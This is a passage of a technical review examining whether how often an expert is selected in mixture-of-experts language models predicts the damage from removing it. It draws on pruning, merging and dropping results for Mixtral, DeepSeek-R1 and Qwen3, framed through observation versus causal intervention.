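# Usage Frequency and Causal Contribution of Experts: Evidence from Pruning, Dropping and Merging in Mixture-of-Experts Models

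## Experts, routers and the reasons for removing experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network, today usually a large language model, that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of input. An ordinary language model uses the same parameters for every token (a word or part of a word). In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, selects a few of them for each token. The number of parameters can therefore grow while the computation per token stays roughly constant. The idea of dividing a task among expert networks dates from the early 1990s. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) turned it into a sparse layer for language models, with up to 137 billion parameters. Many of the largest open-weight models now use layers derived from that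 design.

Because the router makes a discrete choice, anyone who runs the model can count how often each expert is selected. The router selects some experts much more often than others. Engineers who want smaller models have often removed the rarely selected experts, on the assumption that these matter less.

### What happens to a token inside the layer

Most language models today are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. An attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. The model represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Mixtral 8x7B), and each part adds its output to these numbers. The list passes from layer to layer and is called the residual stream. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network.

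Write $u$ for the token's representation as it enters, $E_1, \dots, E_n$ for the experts and $T(u)$ for the set of $k$ experts that the router selects. Leaving out a normalisation step, the layer computes

$$h = u + \sum_{i \in T(u)} g_i(u)\, E_i(u),$$

where $g_i(u)$ is the gate weight of expert $i$.

Suppose there are four experts and $k = 2$. The router multiplies $u$ by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, say 2, 1, 0 and −1. It keeps the two highest scores, which is called "top-k routing". A softmax then exponentiates these two scores and divides each result by their sum, giving gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Only experts 1 and 2 process the token. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight and adds the results to $u$.

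Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) define gate weights this way in *Mixtral of Experts*. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) take the softmax over all the scores before selecting experts in *DeepSeekMoE*, so the remaining weights (0.64 and 0.24 in the example) add up to less than one.

If expert 1 is deleted, the highest remaining scores are 1 and 0, so experts 2 and 3 process the token, again with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Another expert therefore runs in place of the deleted one, and the damage depends on how well its output substitutes for the missing one. A count of selections is a crude statistic because it ignores the weights. Before the deletion, experts 1 and 2 each count as selected once, though expert 1 has nearly three times the weight of expert 2. Shazeer and colleagues noted that one expert may receive a few examples with large weights while another receives many with small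 weights.

### From one expert per token to many small ones

Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that a router must compare at least two experts per token to learn. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, instead sent each token to a single expert. The gate weight is that expert's probability under a softmax over all experts' scores. If the weight were normalized over only the selected expert, it would always equal 1 and give the router no gradient. Each expert also has a fixed capacity per batch, and tokens beyond that capacity skip the layer and continue unchanged along the residual stream. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens, but it means training already included some cases where the layer contributed nothing.

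Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each, 256 in all. In each layer, a router selects two of the eight experts for every token. The model has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for any one token.

Dai and colleagues argued that eight or sixteen experts per layer are too few to divide the labour well, because each expert has to store unrelated kinds of knowledge and several experts learn the same common material. They split each expert into smaller ones and selected proportionally more of them, which allows far more combinations with the same amount of computation. Choosing 8 of 64 experts instead of 2 of 16 raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to over 4.4 billion. They also set aside some shared experts to hold the common material. These process every token regardless of the router's scores, so their usage frequency is always 100% and carries no information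 about their value.

Mixture-of-experts models now usually have many small experts, but developers disagree about whether to include shared experts. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper on an open research model of the same name, compares selecting four of 32 experts with selecting three of 31 plus one shared expert, and reports slightly worse results with the shared expert. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight of 128 experts and has no shared expert, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), which studies the model's routing, reports that it has 30.5 billion parameters and activates 3.3 billion per token.

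Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, selects eight of 384 experts and adds one shared expert. Its developers chose the large pool after small-scale experiments in which they held the number of active experts fixed and varied the total. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that a model with 48 total experts per active expert reached the same loss with 1.69 times less computation than a model with eight per active expert. The model card for the successor, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts per layer, of which the router selects 16.

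| Model | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Routed experts in the model | Usage frequency if use were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base, 32-expert version | 12 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 384 | 3.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 256 | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6,144 | 6.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 60 | 384 | 8 | 1 | 23,040 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 82,432 | 1.8% |

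Whether an expert counts as "rarely used" depends on the model's value in the last column. An expert that processes 5% of tokens is used far less than average in Mixtral but more than twice as much as average in Kimi-K2.

### Why use is partly a product of training

Without a correction, training spreads tokens unevenly across experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the imbalance reinforces itself: an expert that receives more tokens early on improves faster, so the router selects it even more. The OLMoE developers trained one model without any correction, and in its first layer every token initially went to a single expert. A second expert later received some of the tokens. The others remained what *OLMoE* calls "dead weights", which took up memory but processed no tokens.

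There is a hardware problem as well. Developers of large models place experts on different processors, and the processor with the busiest expert holds up all the others. Most developers have therefore added a penalty to the training objective, the load-balancing loss. In the form that Fedus and colleagues gave it, it is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha\, n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that went to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gave to that expert. With perfectly even use both quantities equal $1/n$ and the penalty comes to $\alpha$. If the router sends everything to one expert with full confidence, the penalty is $n$ times as large. The count $f_i$ has no gradient, so training can reduce the penalty only through $P_i$, and the pressure on each $P_i$ is proportional to $f_i$: the busier the expert, the harder training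 pushes its scores down. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main objective.

That formula does not measure whether an expert's output helps the model predict text. The ordinary training loss also shapes the router, so an expert's usage count is a compromise between usefulness and evenness. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows experimentally how much the evenness penalty matters. Training software normally splits a batch into micro-batches of a few sequences, often from a single domain, and computes the penalty inside each one. That forces nearly even use of experts within a single piece of code or mathematics. Qiu and colleagues instead computed the penalty over the whole batch, which requires evenness only across the batch's mix of domains.

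Under the usual method, no expert processed more than 15% of the tokens in Qiu and colleagues' code and mathematics samples. Under the new one, many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics, and the models also predicted held-out text better. The architecture and training text were the same in both cases, so the change in method caused the change in usage. Qiu and colleagues think the usual method partly explains why earlier studies found so little specialisation by subject. Jiang and colleagues, for example, found that Mixtral distributed tokens among its experts in almost the same way for physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy.

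Some newer models don't rely mainly on a penalty to balance load, because its gradients can interfere with learning to predict text. They use a method from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), summarized in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), that gives each expert an adjustable bias. The router adds this bias to the expert's score before selection. After every batch, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. A token can therefore go to an expert that its raw score would not have selected. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines this method with a slight balancing penalty, and its first few layers replace learned selection with a fixed hash function that assigns experts by the token's identity. In those layers, an expert's usage frequency is the combined frequency of the tokens assigned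 to it.

Experts in a balanced model are still used unevenly. *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) measured the spread of gate weight in a balanced baseline model with 256 experts per layer and found it equivalent to using about 188 experts equally. But strong balancing can erase the differences in use that pruning by use relies on. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested this in a toy setting, where the data came from a known number of linear experts and the model had more experts than it needed. Without a balancing penalty, the model reached full accuracy with only about the true number of experts, chosen by their learned mixing weights. With strong balancing, it needed nearly all of its experts. Linear experts are much simpler than a language model, but the mechanism does not depend on linearity.

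### Why and how engineers remove experts

These models need little computation for their size, but they need a lot of memory. The router may choose any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Experts are Equal* that experts make up about 45 billion of Mixtral's 47 billion parameters, or 96%. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Removing two of the eight experts in every layer lets it fit on one.

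Expert pruning permanently deletes whole experts and their rows in the router's matrix. The router then selects from the remaining experts, as in the four-expert example above. Each token still passes through $k$ experts, so pruning saves memory but doesn't change the number of arithmetic operations per token.

Expert merging tries to keep something of what it removes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Merge, Then Compress*, keep the most-used experts as the centres of groups, assign every other expert to the centre whose router scores most resemble its own, and replace each group by one expert with averaged weights:

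$$E_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i E_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},$$

with $\alpha_i$ the usage frequency of expert $i$. Before averaging they reorder the internal units of the experts so that similar units line up. Frequency enters twice here, first in choosing the centres and then in setting the proportions, and Li and colleagues defend this openly: they call activation frequency "a great proxy for its importance".

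Merging two experts stops the router from varying their proportions from token to token. If the router had mixed them 9 to 1 for one token and 2 to 8 for another, the merged expert uses the same proportions for both. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) derive the resulting error under simplifying assumptions and show that it grows with how much the router used to vary the ratio and how far apart the two experts' outputs were. Pruning avoids this error because it removes one expert and lets the router weight each of the others separately. Pruning is also a cleaner test of what a single expert contributes, since a merged expert still contains a diluted copy of the ones it replaced.

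Per-token skipping keeps every expert in the model but runs fewer of them for some tokens, so it saves computation but not memory. In the version that Lu and colleagues propose for Mixtral, the model skips a token's second expert when that expert's gate weight is below a set fraction of the first expert's. They set this fraction for each layer to the median ratio of the two weights in a text sample, so the model skips the second expert for about half the tokens. The choice to skip is made separately for each token, whereas pruning removes an expert for all tokens.

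To measure the damage from removing experts, engineers usually start with the model's loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is measured in nats. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so a loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Lasby and colleagues caution that perplexity can be a misleading measure of compressed models, and they give more weight to tasks that require the model to write out an answer.

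Usage counts come from a calibration set, a text sample that engineers run through the model before deciding what to remove. Lu and colleagues used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, from C4, a large collection of web text. One pass over such a sample gives the usage frequency of every expert. Measuring what the model loses without each expert takes a separate run per expert, and Kimi-K2 has 23,040 experts. Counting takes far less compute, so it would be useful to know whether how often an expert is used indicates how much worse the model would do without it.

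## Usage and contribution as two separate quantities

How often an expert runs depends on the router's scores. How much worse the model would predict text without that expert also depends on what the expert computes, what the remaining experts would supply in its place, and how later layers process the difference. Researchers measure both quantities in more than one way, so it matters which measure a result uses.

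### Measures of use

Take one layer and a text sample of $N$ tokens, $u_1, \dots, u_N$. The usage frequency of expert $i$ is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,i \in T(u_t)\,],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the router selects expert $i$ for token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Some papers report the count without dividing by $N$, which leaves the ranking of experts unchanged. Since the router selects $k$ experts for every token, the frequencies in a layer always add up to $k$, or 200% in Mixtral. One expert can gain use only if others lose it.

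To take account of the gate weights, which frequency ignores, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, also compute the summed gate weight,

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{N} g_i(u_t),$$

with $g_i(u_t) = 0$ wherever the router does not select the expert. Dividing $R_i$ by the number of selections gives the mean gate weight when active, $m_i = R_i / (N f_i)$. It is one of the statistics that Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, compare with the results of removal. Rearranged, the definition reads $R_i / N = f_i\, m_i$: frequency multiplied by mean weight is the summed gate weight per token.

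These measures can rank two experts differently. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens the router selects one expert 400 times with a mean weight of 0.3, and another 200 times with a mean weight of 0.7. The router selects the first expert twice as often, but that expert's summed gate weight is lower (120 versus 140). *MC#* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports mismatches of this kind in Mixtral, including an early-layer expert that the router selected often but with low weights.

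Huang and colleagues multiply frequency and weight in a score with adjustable exponents, $f_i^{\alpha} w_i^{\beta}$. Their weight term $w_i$ is an average over the whole sample. If that average includes a zero for every token that does not use the expert, $w_i$ equals $f_i m_i$ and already contains the frequency. With both exponents at 1, the score is then $f_i^2 m_i$, so a score described as "frequency times weight" can count frequency twice. This puts the expert with 400 selections back in the lead (0.048 against 0.028).

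### Use depends on the text sample

All of these numbers depend on the data as well as the expert. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the activation rate $A_i(D)$ as the frequency of expert $i$ on text from domain $D$, so each expert has one frequency per domain.

Dong and colleagues ranked the 256 routed experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 by gate weight on mathematics, science and programming problems. The top 16 experts were largely different for the three subjects, while the top 128 overlapped more. Sample size mattered much less. Five programming examples identified over 90% of the top 128 experts for programming, and 25 examples identified 99%. The top-128 lists from four sets of competition mathematics problems overlapped by more than 84%. A usage count is therefore more likely to mislead because the sample comes from the wrong domain than because it is too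 small.

*PRIME* (2026) reports near-zero usage on one calibration set for 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, or about 1,500 of its 6,144, but some of those experts may be busy on other text. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in each layer of an instruction-tuned version of this model. They chose the experts once from usage counts on C4 web text and once from counts on programming text. The intact model scored 0.871 on EvalPlus, a set of programming tests. It scored 0.862 after pruning by the programming counts and 0.000 after pruning by the web counts. The web-pruned model still scored 0.904 on grade-school mathematics problems, against 0.923 for the intact model, so it had not broken down in general.

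### Contribution as a difference between two runs

To measure contribution, researchers run the same text through the model with and without an expert. Engmann and colleagues define it for a single token as

$$\Delta L_i(t) = L_t^{(-i)} - L_t,$$

where $L_t$ is the intact model's loss in predicting the token that follows token $t$, and $L_t^{(-i)}$ is the loss when expert $i$ is switched off there. A difference of 0.1 nats means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 10%. The difference can also be negative, because the model sometimes predicts better without an expert.

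Hu and colleagues instead disturb the router's scores slightly and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the originals. They call experts with a large effect "driver experts". They identify "domain experts" separately, by how often and how decisively the router selects them in a domain, and the two groups only partly overlap. The divergence measures the effect of removing an expert less directly than the loss difference does. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the predictions got worse, and an expert may keep running after its score is disturbed.

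The four-expert example from the previous section shows why no measure of use can determine the loss difference. There, deleting expert 1 meant that experts 2 and 3 ran instead of experts 1 and 2, again with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output for that token therefore changes by

$$(0.73E_1 + 0.27E_2) - (0.73E_2 + 0.27E_3) = 0.73E_1 - 0.46E_2 - 0.27E_3.$$

The three coefficients add up to zero, so if the three experts compute the same output for this token, the change is zero. Expert 1 is then redundant for this token, even though it held almost three quarters of the weight. If the outputs differ greatly, deleting expert 1 under the same weights can change the result substantially.

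Liu and colleagues write the general case as

$$\Delta_{i,t} = g_i(u_t)\,E_i(u_t) + \rho_{i,t}.$$

The first term is what the expert supplied. The second, $\rho_{i,t}$, is the effect of rerouting, which changes the weights of the experts that stay and adds the output of the expert that moves up. Usage counts measure neither $\rho_{i,t}$ nor the size of $E_i(u_t)$, which a separate family of pruning scores relies on. Even the full change in a layer's output doesn't determine the change in loss, because later layers may amplify or cancel it. Engmann and colleagues therefore report the shift in the residual stream and the change in loss separately. They set the expert's output to zero instead of letting another expert take over, and the results depend on how the expert is switched off.

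### Observing and intervening

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Judea Pearl (2019) distinguishes the probability of $y$ given that one has observed $x$, written $P(y \mid x)$, from the probability of $y$ given that one has brought $x$ about, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. Pearl's example is a shop that is considering doubling a price. Its records show what customers bought when the price was high before, but those increases happened under particular market conditions, and customers may react differently now. The shop therefore cannot predict the effect of doubling the price from its records alone, however many it has.

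Usage frequency is an observation. Comparing the model's loss on tokens that used an expert with its loss on other tokens does not isolate the expert's contribution, because the type of token is a confounder that influences both the router's choice of experts and the loss. For example, an expert might mostly process rare surnames. The model predicts badly around rare surnames whether or not the expert runs, so the comparison would make the expert look harmful even if it improved every one of those predictions.

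Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the same reasoning to language models in general. When an internal component correlates with a behaviour, the component may cause the behaviour, or some earlier part of the model may cause both. Switching the component off can distinguish the two cases. According to the paper, such an experiment supports a claim about that intervention on the prompts tested, which may not hold for other text.

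*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested the effect of removing, at one layer, an expert that the router naturally selected for a concept such as religion or clock time. The control was the removal of a matched expert that was not the target. Over 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept, removing the target expert did not reliably lower the probability of the concept's words, or of the expected answer, more than removing the control did. For clock time the model had started at 99.98%, which left little room for a change that favoured the control. Both experts may have mattered equally, or other experts may have made up for the loss of either one. In these tests, the router's choice of an expert was therefore not enough to infer that the expert had a reliable, specific effect.

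Pearl points out that a drug trial cannot be rerun on the same patients without the drug. Language models are easier to test because researchers can run the same text twice and change only the expert. When that takes too much compute, they may still use usage counts to predict the result, provided that someone has checked such predictions against actual removals.

### Effect per use and total effect

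What the forecast should be about depends on how one averages $\Delta L_i(t)$ over a text. Suppose an engineer removes expert $i$ throughout a sample. The effect per use, $e_i$, is the average change in loss over the tokens that would have used the expert. The total effect, $C_i$, is the average over all tokens. Splitting the sample into tokens that would have used the expert and tokens that wouldn't gives

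$$C_i = f_i\, e_i + (1 - f_i)\, s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the average change over the tokens that would not have used it. At the layer in question, nothing changes for those tokens. To a first approximation $s_i$ is therefore zero, and

$$C_i \approx f_i\, e_i.$$

In other words, the total effect is roughly frequency times effect per use.

The equation is only approximate because tokens influence one another. When removing an expert changes one token's representation, attention in later layers passes the change to later tokens, including tokens that never used the expert. *Federated Fine-Tuning of Sparsely-Activated Large Language Models on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) describes a rarely used expert that ranked among the most significant in its layer by output error. The tokens it processed had exceptionally high attention scores, so they contributed heavily to other tokens' representations.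 Engmann and colleagues' token-level measure excludes such effects by design, since it switches an expert off at one position and records the loss at that position.

Now compare two hypothetical experts, A and B, ignoring the spread to other tokens for the moment:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Usage frequency | 30% | 0.5% |
| Effect per use | 0.002 nats | 0.6 nats |
| Total effect | 0.0006 nats | 0.003 nats |

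B is used one sixtieth as often as A but has five times its total effect, so pruning the less-used expert would remove the one that contributes more. B's low frequency is not unusual in a model with many small experts, many of which are almost never used on a calibration set, but its effect per use is high. For comparison, when Engmann and colleagues switched off the highest-weighted expert at individual tokens in OLMoE, the average effect ranged from 0.009 to 0.082 nats, depending on the layer.

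If removing B also raised the loss by just 0.003 nats on the 99.5% of tokens that don't use it, the total effect of removing it would double. Measuring an expert's effect only on the tokens that use it can therefore understate its importance, especially for rare experts.

B's average also does not show which text is most affected by its removal. Suppose that all of B's tokens belong to one language, which makes up 2% of the sample. B then processes a quarter of the tokens in that language, and removing it raises the loss there by $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ nats, which increases perplexity by 16%. Over the whole sample, perplexity rises by only 0.3%, which an engineer could easily overlook. On a sample without that language, B's frequency and, to the same approximation, its total effect would both be zero. Total effect therefore depends on the text sample, just as usage does. Effect per use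 depends less directly on the mix of text because it is not multiplied by the share of tokens that use the expert, but it can still vary with the kind of token.

Designers of pruning scores face the same choice between totals and averages per use. Liu and colleagues' general formula has a switch that either adds up an expert's scores over its tokens or divides that sum by the number of those tokens. Dividing is useless for frequency, since a count divided by itself is 1 for every expert. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, score pairs of experts and divide by the number of tokens that use both, to avoid undervaluing pairs that are rarely used together but contribute strongly. Liu and colleagues recommend averages per use when the model's future tasks are unknown, and find that totals can help when the calibration text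 matches a known task. This fits the example of B, whose total effect is a good guide only if the sample contains the right amount of its language.

### Several claims that sound alike

Despite the example of A and B, frequency can still help show which experts the model can spare, even if it is unrelated to effect per use. Suppose two experts have a frequency of 1% and two have a frequency of 10%, and in each pair one expert has an effect per use of 0.01 nats and the other 0.1. Knowing an expert's frequency doesn't help predict its effect per use. But the total effects are 0.0001 and 0.001 nats for the rarely used pair and 0.001 and 0.01 for the frequently used pair, ten times as much on average. If the effects of several removals add up, deleting the two least-used experts has a total effect of 0.0011 nats, compared with an average of 0.006 for deleting two at random.

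How well frequency predicts total effect then depends on which factor varies more. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\ln C_i = \ln f_i + \ln e_i$, provided that all the effects are positive. If the two terms are unrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_e$, the correlation between log frequency and log total effect is

$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

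The correlation is 0.71 if frequencies and effects per use are equally spread on this scale, and 0.45 if effects per use vary twice as widely. It would disappear if effect per use fell just enough as frequency rose to cancel it. Between A and B the fall is more than enough, since B's effect per use is 300 times A's, but two invented experts are not evidence about the thousands in a real model.

"Frequency differs from contribution" can therefore mean any of the following:

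1. Frequency and contribution are not identical. This is true by definition and needs no experiment.
2. Frequency ranks experts poorly by total effect. Showing this takes removal results for many experts, and frequency might rank them poorly and still do better than chance.
3. Frequency is uninformative about effect per use. An expert's share of tokens then doesn't help to predict what its absence costs at a token that would have used it.
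4. Frequency is uninformative altogether, for total effect as well. Deleting the least-used experts would then be no better than deleting experts at random.

If removing an expert hurts performance on average, usage frequency must be informative about effect per use, total effect, or both, as in the example of the four experts. Frequency can be uninformative about both in a layer so redundant that removing any expert has almost no effect, but then an engineer has no effect to predict.

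It is often unclear which claim a published statement makes. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) concludes that activation frequency alone is "not a reliable indicator of expert importance". Its evidence is that DeepSeek-V2-Lite loses more than 10% on mathematical reasoning when it keeps only the 75% of experts with the highest activation probability. This shows that the least-used quarter contributes something as a group, but not that frequency ranks experts badly, because deleting a different quarter might have done more harm. Engmann and colleagues test effect per use. Among experts selected for the same token, they find no reliable relation in three models between an expert's usage and the harm from removing it. Frequency could still be a fair predictor of total effect.

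There is direct evidence that usage frequency is at least somewhat informative. Huang and colleagues compared statistics for deciding which of Mixtral's experts to store at higher numerical precision. Choosing by frequency gave better perplexity than choosing by gate weight, which beat a random choice. Dong and colleagues tested deletion, a stronger intervention than reducing precision. They kept half of DeepSeek-R1's experts in each layer and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. The intact model averaged 67.2. Keeping random experts gave 17.4, keeping the most frequently used gave 31.6, and choosing by summed gate weight, from the same calibration text, gave 56.5. In that model, frequency was clearly better than chance but still a poor way to rank experts.

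## Dropping the least-used experts in Mixtral

In removal tests on Mixtral 8x7B, whose experts are few and large, usage frequency has done worse than it did on DeepSeek-R1.

If usage frequency ranked experts by total effect, deleting the least-used ones would do less damage than deleting experts at random, and little more than deleting the least harmful set. Random removal is easy to test, but trying every set to find the least harmful one is infeasible. There are 28 ways to remove two of eight experts from one layer, and so about $2 \times 10^{46}$ ways to do it in all 32 layers.

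### Searching one layer at a time

Lu and colleagues got around this by treating each layer separately. They ran their C4 sample through the intact model and stored what entered and left each mixture-of-experts layer. For every subset $C$ of $r$ experts, they fed the stored inputs to the layer with only those experts in it, and they kept the subset whose outputs came closest to the originals:

$$\min_{|C| = r} \lVert F'(x, C) - F(x) \rVert_F.$$

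Here $F(x)$ is the layer's original output, $F'(x, C)$ is the output of the reduced layer, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences over all tokens and output dimensions. This distance is the reconstruction error. Removing two experts leaves 28 subsets to try per layer, and the whole search took about 30 minutes. Removing four leaves 70 subsets per layer, and the search took about 90 minutes. The remaining experts received no further training.

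Unlike a usage count, reconstruction error includes the effect of rerouting and measures the combined effect of removing a set of experts. But it is only a proxy for the loss, and each layer's search does not account for deletions in earlier layers. Lu and colleagues also tried pruning the layers in order, so that each search did account for them. This raised the average test score slightly with two experts removed, from 64.22 to 64.48, but lowered it from 59.57 to 57.53 with four removed. They suspect the search overfitted the small calibration set.

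### Results on eight tests

Lu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing experts, on the base version of Mixtral and on the Instruct version, which has extra training in following instructions. The scores are average percentages over eight tests:

| Experts removed by | Base, 2 per layer | Base, 4 per layer | Instruct, 2 per layer | Instruct, 4 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 67.58 | 67.58 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
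| Lowest usage frequency | 60.77 | 55.83 | 65.48 | 60.92 |
| Random choice | 63.04 | 56.41 | 67.03 | 61.15 |
| Reconstruction search | 64.22 | 59.57 | 67.45 | 63.88 |

Dropping the least-used experts gave the worst result in every column. Removing two experts from each layer of the base model lowered the score by 6.8 points when they were chosen by frequency, 4.5 when they were chosen at random, and 3.4 when they were chosen by the search.

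The individual tests are much less uniform. This table gives the score after frequency pruning minus the score after random removal, in points:

| Test | Base, 2 | Base, 4 | Instruct, 2 | Instruct, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge (harder school science) | +1.0 | +4.0 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| ARC-easy (easier school science) | +0.3 | +5.3 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
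| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | +0.2 | −3.0 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | −0.2 | +3.6 | −1.2 | +3.1 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | −5.0 | −1.6 | −0.9 | +4.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | −5.6 | −7.8 | −3.8 | −6.7 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | −9.4 | −5.8 | −9.7 | −5.8 |

When two experts are removed from the base model, removing the least-used ones gives a lower average score than random removal because of BoolQ, MMLU and RTE. On the other five tests together, it scores very slightly higher. When four experts are removed from the Instruct model, removing the least-used ones scores higher than random removal on six of the eight tests but still has the lower average. On ARC-challenge and HellaSwag, it scores higher than random removal in every comparison.

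RTE has only 277 questions, so a gap of 9.4 points comes to 26 questions, and chance alone moves a score by about three points either way. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance variation in the questions can't explain the gap there. But random removal also beat the reconstruction search on MMLU in all four settings (60.77 against 58.72 in the first). The usage counts and the search both relied on C4, and web text may be a poor guide to which experts matter for exam questions.

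*Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separately compared the two methods on MMLU, BoolQ, OpenBookQA and RTE, without a random baseline, and also found that frequency did worse than the search. With two experts removed per layer, the search averaged 59.9 and frequency 54.1. With four removed, the averages were 50.8 and 45.7. On Mixtral 8x22B, a larger model also with eight experts per layer, the search scored 66.2 and frequency 63.3 with two removed, and 59.6 and 50.0 with four removed.

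Zhang and colleagues also tried a search that did not use reconstruction error. In each layer, they tried removing each possible pair of experts and scored the resulting model on MMLU. They then combined the best removals from all the layers, which gave a model that scored 62.2 on MMLU. Lu and colleagues' random removal had scored 60.8, which is surprisingly close for a method that uses no information, though it may have been a lucky draw.

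### How much a random choice can vary

Lu and colleagues don't state how many random selections they tried, but their scores suggest they tried only one. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so a single run's score must be a multiple of 0.2%. RTE has 277, so a single run's score must match a whole number of correct answers out of 277. All eight random-removal scores on these two tests meet these conditions. If each score were an average of two runs, it would meet them only about half the time, and all eight would do so with a probability of about 1 in 256.

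A single random draw is a poor baseline in Mixtral because a few experts matter far more than the rest, so the result depends heavily on whether the draw removes one of them. Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, removed Mixtral's experts one at a time and measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Some removals had a negligible effect, while others raised perplexity abruptly, and the same experts stood out on other tasks and datasets. Removing two random experts per layer has a one in four chance of deleting any particular expert, and removing four has an even chance.

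Jaiswal and colleagues also report very different results from two runs of the same procedure. They removed one random expert per layer, once as a complete experiment and once as the first round of a gradual schedule. Perplexity on C4 was 11.25 in one run and 7.94 in the other, compared with 7.44 for the intact model.

### Frequency among sixteen criteria

Jaiswal and colleagues then compared 16 criteria for choosing which experts to delete, in four families:

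- Weight criteria use only the model's parameters, such as the size of an expert's row in the router's matrix.
- Usage criteria include usage frequency, the share of the vocabulary that an expert processes, and the number of tokens that two experts have in common.
- Activation criteria look at the expert's outputs, for instance their size or how much they vary.
- Gradient criteria look at how training would change the expert's weights.

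For each criterion, they tried deleting the lowest-scoring expert and, separately, the highest-scoring one. In every round they deleted one expert per layer, briefly trained the smaller model to predict C4 text, and recalculated the scores.

Jaiswal and colleagues found that activation norm and gradient entropy did best, both ahead of usage frequency. They report frequency's results only as a curve in a plot, so the size of the difference is hard to state, but their table of the best criterion from each family gives a rough idea of the range. With half of the Instruct model's experts removed, perplexity was 9.99 for activation norm, 10.45 for gradient entropy, 10.43 for token overlap and 10.70 for router weights, compared with 13.71 for random removal and 7.82 for the intact model. Token overlap is the table's entry for the usage family, so it did better than plain frequency.

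Two of these criteria still use frequency. The token-overlap rule finds the two experts in a layer with the most tokens in common, since the overlap suggests that one could replace the other. It uses frequency only to pick the less used of the two for deletion. Activation norm takes the square root of the summed squares of each output dimension over all the tokens an expert processed, then adds up the results. If an expert's outputs have a typical size $a$ and it processes $n$ tokens, its score grows roughly as $a\sqrt{n}$, so an expert used four times as much gets about twice the score for the same output size. Activation norm, the best criterion in the suite, is therefore partly a measure of usage, but it gives usage less weight than a plain count does and also depends on output size.

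Counting does better in one comparison in the same paper. With half of the experts removed, average accuracy fell by 13.05 points for activation norm, 13.78 for SEER-MoE (an earlier method based on counting) and 14.38 for Lu and colleagues' search. Jaiswal and colleagues took the SEER-MoE figure from the SEER-MoE paper because they had no code to rerun the method, so differences in set-up could easily explain gaps this small.

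### An expert's value changes as others go

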